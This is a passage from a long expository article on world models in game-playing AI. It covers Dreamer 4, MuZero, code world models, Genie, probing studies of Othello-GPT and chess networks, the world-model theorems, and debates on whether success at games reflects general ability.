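| VPT, an OpenAI agent that imitates players | 270,000 hours of YouTube video, with actions estimated by another network | No | Sticks in 53% of episodes |
| Imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images | Relevant parts of the 2,541 hours of recordings | No | Iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes |
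| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recordings | No | Iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, diamond in 0.7% |

The last three agents had an hour per episode. Experienced people need about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to find a diamond, so seven successes in 1,000 episodes is still far from competent play. Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed series of prompts that specified which item to work towards next. DreamerV3 found that order by itself, but it played an easier version of the game in which crafting an item took one action, while Dreamer 4 had to operate the crafting menu with the mouse.

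The comparisons with imitation are stronger evidence for practising in a model. Dreamer 4 did better after imagined practice than when it only imitated players, and the gap widened as the items became harder to get. It also got the items faster. Hafner and colleagues tested the model separately by asking a person to do 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which would add whole structures after the player had placed a few blocks. However, Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes changed without cause.

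The model can also learn from video that mostly lacks recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions scored 85% to 100% as high as with all the actions, depending on the measure. In another test, the model was trained on video with actions from Minecraft's ordinary landscape and video without actions from the game's two other worlds, which look very different. Its responses to actions in those two worlds were still 76% to 80% as accurate as when it was trained with all the actions. If this holds beyond Minecraft, models could gain most of their knowledge from ordinary video, which rarely comes with a record of actions.

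### MuZero and value equivalence

Dreamer's world model has to reconstruct the screen, so it learns details, such as clouds and wallpaper, that make no difference to the player. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) measures a model's error by how it affects planning rather than by statistical fit. By that standard, a model could omit these details entirely.

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) follows this idea. It keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the simulator with three learned functions:

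*s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)  (representation)
*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)  (dynamics)
**p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ)  (prediction)

The representation function *h* turns the observations so far into an internal state *s*⁰. The dynamics function *g* takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns the expected reward and the next internal state. The prediction function gives the same two outputs as AlphaZero's network, a probability for each move and a value. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies *h* once and *g* three times, without producing a picture of the board. It receives the list of legal moves for the real position, but not for later positions in the search.

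Training starts from a position in a recorded game. MuZero applies *g* to the five actions that actually followed, and at every step compares three predictions with what the game and the search produced:

loss = Σₖ [error in reward + error in value + error in move probabilities]

A small extra term in the loss discourages large weights, as in AlphaZero. The target for the value comes from the rewards or the result that followed, and the target for the move probabilities is each move's share of visits in the search. The loss does not compare *s*ᵏ with the real board, so the internal state can take any form as long as these three predictions are accurate.

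MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also learned Atari games, where AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey, describes MuZero's model as one that predicts only what is needed for planning.

The theory behind this is value equivalence. Two models are equivalent for a set of policies if they assign the same value to each of those policies from every situation. They may disagree about everything else. For example, a model of the five-stone game could leave out the size of the pile, keep only the remainder when it is divided by three, and count a player who faces remainder 0 as having lost.

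| Stones left | What the model keeps | True value under best play | True value under random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 9/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This model is as good as the full rules for best play. It gives every pile its correct value, and a planner that uses it will always leave the opponent a multiple of three. But it doesn't distinguish five stones from two, or three stones from an empty table, so it can't predict how long the game will last. A model also has to keep more information about the game if it must give correct values for more policies. This one fails for random play, where piles of five and two have different values, because it can give them only one.

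This weakens one of the arguments for learning a model. The remainder would be useless to an agent trying to make the game last as long as possible, but a model that predicted the number of stones would work well. MuZero's training encourages it to keep such facts only if they help to predict rewards, values or moves, though it does not force it to discard the others. MuZero also can't learn much from video without rewards, the source of most of Dreamer 4's knowledge. On the other hand, a network trained to predict every visible detail can waste capacity and still miss the few pixels that matter, such as the ball in Breakout.

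### How much practice a model saves

Researchers have compared these designs on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is about two hours of play per game, roughly as much as the human testers had. Researchers usually report scores on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is the human testers' score.

SimPLe (2019), which introduced the benchmark, learned to predict video frames and trained its policy on those predictions. It averaged well under half the human score. Three later agents that also practise in a learned model passed the human average: IRIS (2022) with about 105%, DreamerV3 with about 110%, and DIAMOND (2024) with about 146%. IRIS predicts a frame as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model predicts words, while DIAMOND generates the frame from noise.

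These averages overstate how well the agents usually play, because very high scores in a few games pull them up. DIAMOND's median score was about 37%, so in most of the games it played far worse than a person with the same amount of practice.

No single design clearly leads on the benchmark either. EfficientZero (2021), a descendant of MuZero, averaged about 194%. It added a training signal that pushes the predicted internal state towards the one formed from the next real observation, because rewards and values alone had provided little information when the agent could play for only two hours. In 2023 a model-free agent called BBF reached about 225% without planning or imagined practice, though it too trained its network to predict its own future internal features. EfficientZero V2 (2024) then reached about 243%. Learning to predict the future helps an agent learn from little experience,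 but the benefit may come more from the better internal features this produces than from simulating outcomes.

### World models written as programs

A neural network spreads what it has learned across millions of numbers, where people can't easily check it. Some researchers instead ask a language model to write the world model as an ordinary program. For the five-stone game it might produce:

```
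def move(pile, take):
    pile = pile - take
    return pile, pile == 0    # stones left, and is the game over?
```

A planner can run this program any number of times, and its errors do not grow with the number of moves, as they can in a network that takes its own predictions as input. It also works for piles that nobody has seen. But it mistakenly allows a player to take two stones from a pile of one, which leaves −1 stones and a game that never ends. Someone has to try that move to find the mistake, because real players never make it and so it does not appear in records of their games.

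*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a DeepMind study, applied this approach to ten board and card games, four of them invented for the study. A language model read the rules and some sample games, then wrote a simulator in Python. A tree search used the simulator to choose moves. In nine of the ten games, this agent matched or beat Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

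*AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on finding errors. It divides the work among several language-model agents. One searches the web for details missing from the description of the environment, and another writes and runs the program. Two more test the program. One of them writes small checks of individual rules, while the other plays in the environment to look for unreachable goals or facts that change inconsistently. The programming agent uses their report to repair the program, then submits it again.

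On a benchmark of 103 environments, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote programs that ran 93.1% of the time with this system and 45.5% when it answered in one attempt. The text of the single-attempt programs was slightly more similar to the reference programs (82.8% against 81.0%), so textual similarity was a poor guide to whether a program ran. A program can also run and still model its environment inaccurately. Agreement with the reference was only 63.7 out of 100 for the conditions under which actions are allowed, and 68.2 for the effects of actions.

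The testing agents work from a written description, so they can find contradictions in a program but may not notice that the description itself is wrong. Checks against real play would catch some of these errors. The approach suits games especially well because their rules are short and exact, whereas writing a short program to simulate the towel in the robot's gripper seems harder.

### Generated worlds as training grounds

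The models described so far each imitate one environment. Google DeepMind's Genie models instead generate a new playable world from a prompt, which could give agents unlimited places to practise. These worlds have become steadily more stable. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that Genie 2 stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that Genie 3 generates worlds that respond in real time at 24 frames per second and remain largely consistent for several minutes. If a player turns away from a tree and comes back, the tree is usually still there, because the model can refer to what it generated up to a minute earlier. Google DeepMind tested a version of SIMA, its agent for three-dimensional games, in these worlds. SIMA received a goal and sent movement commands, and Genie 3 generated what followed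 without access to the goal.

The trial showed that an agent can act in a generated world, but not that it learns anything there that it can use elsewhere. Reinforcement learning also requires a reward, which generated images do not provide. Hafner and colleagues could not compare Genie 3 with Dreamer 4 because Genie 3's controls were limited to camera movements and a single general-purpose "interact" button.

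Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to selected testers in October 2026. Users can change the weather or add characters by typing while the world is running, and Gemini models help keep events coherent. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* puts the limit for a consistent scene at two minutes, twice that of Genie 3. The comparison seems to refer to Genie 3's one-minute visual memory, since DeepMind had already claimed that Genie 3's worlds stayed generally consistent for several minutes. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives no exact figure, only a limit of "a few minutes" on continuous interaction, and warns that details and objects can drift, more so in longer sessions or after several complicated edits.

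DeepMind lists training agents such as SIMA as a possible use of Genie 4. An experienced Minecraft player needs 20 minutes to find a diamond, so a world that lasts a few minutes could teach only parts of that task. Simulating interactions among several agents is another stated weakness, so Genie 4 can't yet provide reliable practice at many competitive games.

Matrix-Game 4.0, from the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, avoids drift by moving some of the network's work to an ordinary game engine. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the engine tracks the physics, the positions of objects and the player's actions, and draws a crude version of the scene, which the network turns into detailed images. An object that leaves the screen stays in the engine's memory, so it can't change or disappear just because it's out of view. Kunlun reports 60 frames per second on a single consumer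 graphics card, at the low resolution of 480p.

Developers can turn a shooting game into a racing game by changing the engine's code, without retraining the network. A coding agent can also change the rules during play when the player asks for it in words. But a person or program must first write the rules. For an agent that has to learn how an unfamiliar environment works, Matrix-Game offers only better pictures of a world that already has a simulator.

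## World models that form without being designed

DreamerV3 and MuZero have world models because engineers built them in. The third view is that a capable enough system acquires a world model whether or not its engineers intended it to. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation, because the world is its own best model. The case against his view is based on a mathematical proof about agents that can pursue many goals, and on experiments that examine the internals of networks trained on games.

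### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and, when given a goal, chooses one definite action in each situation.

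A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It can also be a set of alternative sequences, where completing any one counts as success. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often as an ideal agent.

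The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with a probability *p* that the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter asks the robot to push the door ten times, and to make one of two things happen: either the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot's first action commits it to one of the two. If *p* is 0.3, the chances are as follows:

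| *r* | Door opens at most *r* times | Door opens more than *r* times | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most |

An ideal robot switches at *r* = 3, which happens only if *p* is between about 0.26 and 0.36. So the experimenter learns *p* to within about a tenth by watching which bets the robot takes, without seeing the door or inside the robot. With 100 pushes, the range shrinks to about a hundredth. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a full table of transition probabilities, which a planner could use as a world model.

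A less than ideal robot may switch a little early or late, so the estimate *p̂* is less exact. Its error satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *p* = 0.3, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as an ideal one, the limit rises to about 0.2. If that agent does as well relative to an ideal one at depth 1,001, the limit falls to 0.06. Long goals require an accurate model because small mistakes in it add up over many steps.

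Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the first of these agents could be wrong by nearly 0.005, about five times the true value, so it may not have learned that the outcome is possible.

Agents that aim only for an immediate result do not need a detailed world model. A robot that must choose between two buttons, and succeeds only if the light comes on at once, needs to know only which button is more reliable. It would behave the same way whether the buttons worked 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover even a rough estimate of a transition probability from such an agent's choices.

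They also tested the procedure on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered longer goals.

### Hidden states and random choices

The original theorem covers environments with chance events, such as the sticky door, but it requires the agent to see everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. An agent that randomizes reveals less, because it can choose each side of a bet some of the time. The agent must therefore have δ below 0.5, since with δ of 0.5 or more it could decide every bet by coin toss and reveal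 nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between just two sequences, such as the door opening once and the door staying shut twice in a row. An ideal agent prefers the first if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)², which happens when *p* is above about 0.38. Varying the lengths of the two sequences narrows *p* down, and the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

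The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. The agent has no deadline, so it can wander at random until it reaches the right state. The only skill it needs is to work out at the start which bet is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, even an ideal agent might not know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

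Neither version of the theorem directly covers a program like AlphaZero, which pursues a single goal. The list of moves that wins the five-stone game, for example, doesn't help someone who wants the game to last exactly four turns. The proof requires competence at many goals but not at every possible one, since Richens and colleagues use only about *n* specially chosen bets for each probability.

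The theorem also leaves open how the agent stores or uses what it knows. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy it, and an agent using that table would never simulate anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, would not count the table as a world model, because they see the debate as being about how a system works inside, not how accurate it is. On their definition, a network has a world model if a simple function can read the state of the world from its internal activity, so testing for one requires examining that activity.

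### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games written as lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". The moves were legal but otherwise random, and the model was trained only to predict the next move. The training data contained no boards and did not state that E3 is next to E4 or that there are two colours of disc.

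Training reduced the share of the network's top predictions that were illegal moves from 93% to 0.01%. To test whether it had only memorized games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The network processes each game in eight layers, and each layer produces a list of 512 numbers called activations. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use these activations to predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. At the seventh layer, the probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26.2% of squares when given activations from an untrained network, so most of the information about the board came from training.

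Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board in choosing a move, which an accurate probe alone does not show. They ran the network on an unfinished game and adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. Later layers partly restored the old colour, so the researchers repeated the adjustment layer by layer before the network finished its prediction. If the network used the represented board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.

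"Emergent World Representations" tested a network trained to predict legal Othello moves by editing the board state encoded in its activations. Each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it predicted counted as a mistake. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes per position when judged against the edited board, and editing the activations reduced this to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized the right answers for those boards from its training games.

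These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified at least a fifth of the squares when trained to identify discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its representation of a black disc changes every turn. Training linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" raised their accuracy from about 75% to 99.5%.

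This also made the intervention much simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where *x* is the activations, *d* is the direction that stands for "mine" on that square, and α sets the strength of the change. This left 0.10 mistakes per position, about as few as the earlier method.

A world model, in the sense used so far, includes both the current state and how actions change it, so a board position is only half of one. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that the network has the other half too. It also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and removing this signal for one disc made it predict moves largely as though that disc had not been flipped. This shows that the network tracks the effects of moves already made, which is simpler than trying out possible future moves.

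Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. To compare how the models represented the board, they looked for a transformation that would align one model's activations with another's, rather than training probes. The representations were very similar, which makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of one network or of the probing method. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, so the knowledge seems to come from the games.

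### Pieces and player strength in chess

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two versions of a network to predict the next character in the text of 16 million chess games between people. The larger version made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating games it had seen.

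Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the network's internal representation of the board, without changing the text of the game. Before this edit, only 41% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the network often moved that piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. Erasing one pawn also blurred the network's representation of other pawns.

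The network had also learned about the players' skill. A probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% for an untrained network. Information about skill helps predict moves because strong and weak players choose different ones.

Karvonen changed how well the network played by adjusting its internal estimate of player skill. He took the average activations for games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played. In games that started after 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate from 17% to 43%. From the normal starting position, adding the difference raised its win rate only from 70% to 72%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 12%. He suggests that the random openings resemble weak play, so the network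 predicts more weak moves. A network trained to predict people may therefore play below its ability, because its training rewards the likely move rather than the best one.

### Looking ahead without a search program

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built like AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed its tree search to test whether the network looks ahead by itself. They selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In a typical solution, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player delivers checkmate.

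The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could look for traces of the third move on the square where the moved piece would land. They made a copy of each puzzle with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that ruined the solution. Then they ran the network on the original and replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered copy.

Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations for the landing square of the third move in one of the later layers. This sharply reduced the network's preference for the right first move, on average by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations for other squares had much less effect, even when they picked the square with the largest effect out of 61 for each puzzle. The third move's landing square should not be special if the network only used rules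 of thumb about the present position.

They also found a connection that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million comparable ones in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability given to the correct move. A probe could predict the best third move, which is the player's second, with 92% accuracy before the first had been played. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies a great deal between positions.

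Leela is a less clear-cut example than Othello-GPT because of how it was trained. Nobody built look-ahead into the network, but it learned by imitating the results of a tree search that used the exact rules of chess, so it may have compressed a designed search instead of developing its own. An agent that plays Sokoban is better evidence that look-ahead can form without being designed, because it learned without any search to imitate. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

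*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find plans in a model-free agent's activations. The plans predicted the long-term effects of the agent's actions, and changing them changed what it did. They appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better when given extra computation before a move. The agent's planning resembles a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the solution at the same time.

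A network may find a good move internally and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move each layer of the Leela network would choose if the later layers did nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was different. The traces of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet, safe move instead.

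The part of the network that evaluates positions rated the position after the winning move higher in 97% of these cases. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken the late layers' bias toward safe moves, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had missed. Look-ahead therefore competes with habits that are right in most positions. Finding a world model inside an agent doesn't establish that the agent's behaviour depends on it.

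### What a probe can establish

A probe learns from examples, so it might itself compute the information that its user believes the network represents. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a critical review of this research, raises this problem for the first Othello study. The network's activations might hold only a compressed list of the moves, from which a powerful probe could learn to reconstruct the board. Comparison with an untrained network does not fully rule this out, because training could make the list of moves easier to read without producing a representation of the board.

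Nanda's linear probes better address the concern that a probe might work out the board itself, since a weighted sum is too simple to calculate which discs each move has flipped. But even a linear probe can mislead if the input already contains the answer in a simple form. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a linear function can recover some geography from tables that count which words occur near each other. They therefore call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function cannot read it directly from the input.

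A probe can also find information that the network never uses. The interventions on Othello and chess networks address this objection, because editing the represented board changes the moves in the expected way. Richens and colleagues still see some ambiguity, because a researcher has to decide in advance which facts to look for, and it can be unclear whether the world model lies in the network, the probe or the two together. Their own method needs no probe, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network.

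### Many small rules

In a 2024 blog post described in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a group of student researchers accepted that Othello-GPT represents the board but argued that it computes the board from many local rules. For example, one unit in the network responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Another treats B4 as empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves. A single rule can be wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board.

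Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. If the network worked out the board first and then derived the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, more often towards the end. When few squares are empty, the network can perhaps tell from a square's neighbours alone whether it is playable. Editing the represented board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 mistakes on average, so the network seems to use such shortcuts alongside its represented board.

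The evidence that a board representation exists and affects the moves still holds despite the local rules, but those rules could limit what the network can do in a new situation. A person who knows Othello can play on a 10 × 10 board at once, because the rules of the game are the same. A network that relies on separate rules about squares such as A4 and B4 would have none for squares that did not exist in training. The review suggests that people form more general models partly because they can't remember so many separate rules, and that networks might need similar constraints.

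Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this kind of generality in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They reasoned that a network that had learned the law behind its data should apply that law when it learns a related task from a few examples. They trained one network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately, and then trained it further to predict the force acting on a planet. Newton's law of gravity explains both the paths and the forces, but the network's predicted forces did not follow it. When the researchers fitted formulas to these predictions, they got laws that made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems.

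Their results for Othello were similar. Networks trained on moves and then taught to reconstruct boards often got squares wrong, but the mistaken board tended to allow the same next moves as the true one. The networks seem to have kept the distinctions needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the others, as MuZero's training also allows. But linear probes can recover nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, so a network may hold information that it does not readily use when it learns something new.

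The theorem is compatible with these failures. It applies to agents that already succeed at many goals requiring long sequences of steps, while a predictor of orbits or legal moves has learned one task and takes no actions. If Richens and colleagues are right, training a network on a wide range of such goals should push it towards learning how its environment actually works. Accurate prediction in a single game gives much less reason to expect this.

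## Whether success in games shows general ability

A network can predict Othello moves almost perfectly and still get squares wrong when it has to reconstruct the board. Sceptics similarly argue that a game-playing program can be the best in the world at one game without having learned much that is useful elsewhere.

### From one game to many

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and some commentators described this as the first step of an AI revolution. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called such reasoning the first-step fallacy, which assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single scale, so that any gain in the first is progress towards the second. *Playing With AI* (2026), which tests language models on the text adventure *Zork*, repeats his comparison of this reasoning to thinking that a monkey climbing a tree is on its way to the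 moon.

The history of game-playing programs gives this objection some support. The 2017 survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* pointed out that neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could play even draughts without retraining. AlphaZero's training method was more general, but *Learning to Play* notes that people still had to design the network's input and output layers. For each game, someone had to decide how to turn the board into numbers and which output would stand for which move.

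Many researchers who work on games would accept all of this. They use games the way geneticists use the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which is easy to breed and simple enough to understand. A game's rules limit what can happen, which makes it easier to find out why a method works or fails. On this view, a trained Go network needn't be good for anything except Go, as long as researchers learn something about search or self-play by building it.

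After Deep Blue's victory, some researchers looked for a harder problem and started a competition called general game playing. A program receives the rules of a game in a formal language similar to the programming language Prolog and has to play without further help from its programmers. It must also generate its own inputs and outputs from the rules. The program can search ahead in a game it has never played, but this generality depends on someone first writing down the rules, which serve as an exact simulator.

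Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, helped set up a General Video Game Playing competition to do the same for video games. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he argued that doing well on a benchmark takes a broader set of skills as its games become more varied. He was willing to call an AI intelligent "by any reasonable standard" if it could play almost any video game and also create many kinds of them.

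### The 2026 argument

Ten years later, Togelius and colleagues argued in a paper that AI was nowhere near meeting this standard. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary by NYU Tandon, the engineering school at Togelius's university, describes a different problem for each of the main ways to build a game-playing system.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to master the exact situations they practised in. Shifting the colours or positions on the screen, which a person might hardly notice, can make such an agent useless. These agents also often need millions or billions of simulated plays to learn. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives a milder example from the paper, an agent driven by curiosity that may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. The article compares this with the ten hours or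 less that people usually take to work out a new game's mechanics, which is a different task from finishing it. NYU Tandon estimates that a skilled person needs "perhaps tens of hours" to learn a new game, a range that would include the agent's 37 hours. The larger difference is that the agent has to start again for the next game, while a person can use most of what they learned from the last one.

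Programs that plan with tree search are more general because they depend less on earlier practice. However, they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't offer. An agent can learn the simulator instead, as MuZero does, but then it needs a lot of practice.

In principle, a language model can play a game without a simulator or practice at that game. But Togelius and colleagues argue that a model's success depends on its harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. When a language model plays a well-known game successfully, engineers have often written a harness for that game, with tools that interpret the screen and track progress. Without these tools, performance drops sharply. The researchers suspect that the cause is the training data, which contains vast amounts of text but few sequences of game states and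 actions.

A model that can't play a simple arcade game may still be able to program one. The paper's explanation is that programming is itself an unusually well-behaved game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from running the code or its tests. Language models have also trained on an enormous amount of code. If this is right, their skill at programming is weak evidence of how well they handle tasks that lack these features. The explanation also implies that models might become good at other games with enough training on them, so it doesn't show a permanent limit.

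Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether an AI can play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam, the largest store for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. The AI must not have trained on any of these games, and it gets only as much playing time as a person would need. According to the paper, current methods are "nowhere near" this and nobody is seriously attempting it. Some popular games have no obvious way to win, so anyone applying the test would have to decide what counts as winning. Popular Science mentions *Red Dead Redemption*, which has missions with clear endings, but much of the point is to live as a morally troubled outlaw.

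The test also favours people, as the paper partly acknowledges when it calls good games "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". A new player already knows from years among real objects that keys open doors and that falling is dangerous. Giving an AI the same playing time doesn't give it this background, so a failure might reflect missing knowledge rather than poor learning. But a language model also starts with an advantage, because it has been trained on far more text about keys, doors and games than any player has read.

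### Language models in unfamiliar games

Language models can often apply the rules of a game when given them in writing. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four models: two versions of Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. The models received formal descriptions of games from the general game playing competitions, and had to list the legal moves and work out the state of the game after one or more steps. The researchers also disguised the wording of the rules, in case the models were relying on familiar words or on games they had seen in training. Three of the four did well in most settings, although they made more mistakes as the number of steps grew.

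Choosing good moves is harder than applying the rules. In 2025 Togelius and others adapted the software from the video game competition into GVGAI-LLM, a test for language models. The model receives a simple arcade game as a grid of text characters and chooses one action at a time. Researchers can quickly write new games in the software's description language, so a model can't do well just by having seen the old ones in training. Models often made basic errors about where things were and how to reach them, and prompts that gave positions more clearly only partly helped. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said that all of the models "absolutely suck."

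*AI GameStore* (2026) comes closer to the test with the top 100 games. Its researchers had language models write small, standardized versions of games from the Steam and App Store popularity charts, and people checked and refined the results. Human players and seven leading models that can process images then played 100 of these games for short periods. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. The models did worst on games that required learning how the game's world works, remembering things or planning.

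The study argues for using games that people made for other people, because nearly all games drawn at random from all possible rule sets would be ones nobody would want to build or play, and success at those would be a strange measure of intelligence. This is a reasonable choice for measuring how close machines are to people, but it leaves open whether a system could do badly on these games and still be general in some less human way.

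Other tests use games that the models already know about. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, opened the Kaggle Game Arena, where language models play against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Some earlier games ended because a model could not produce a legal move in the allowed number of attempts. The Arena shows which model is better at chess, but a model can win without being good by human standards. Chess is also among the games that people have written about most.

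AI Engineer's *Measuring AGI Through Games No One Has Seen Before* (2025), based on a talk by Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, discusses attempts by Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models to play Pokémon games. Guides to these games are all over the internet, so finishing a game doesn't show how well a model learns something new. Kamradt instead proposes giving models a game with unfamiliar rules and measuring how efficiently they learn those rules compared with people.

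### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small two-dimensional puzzle games. The games are turn-based, with no time pressure. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and even what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

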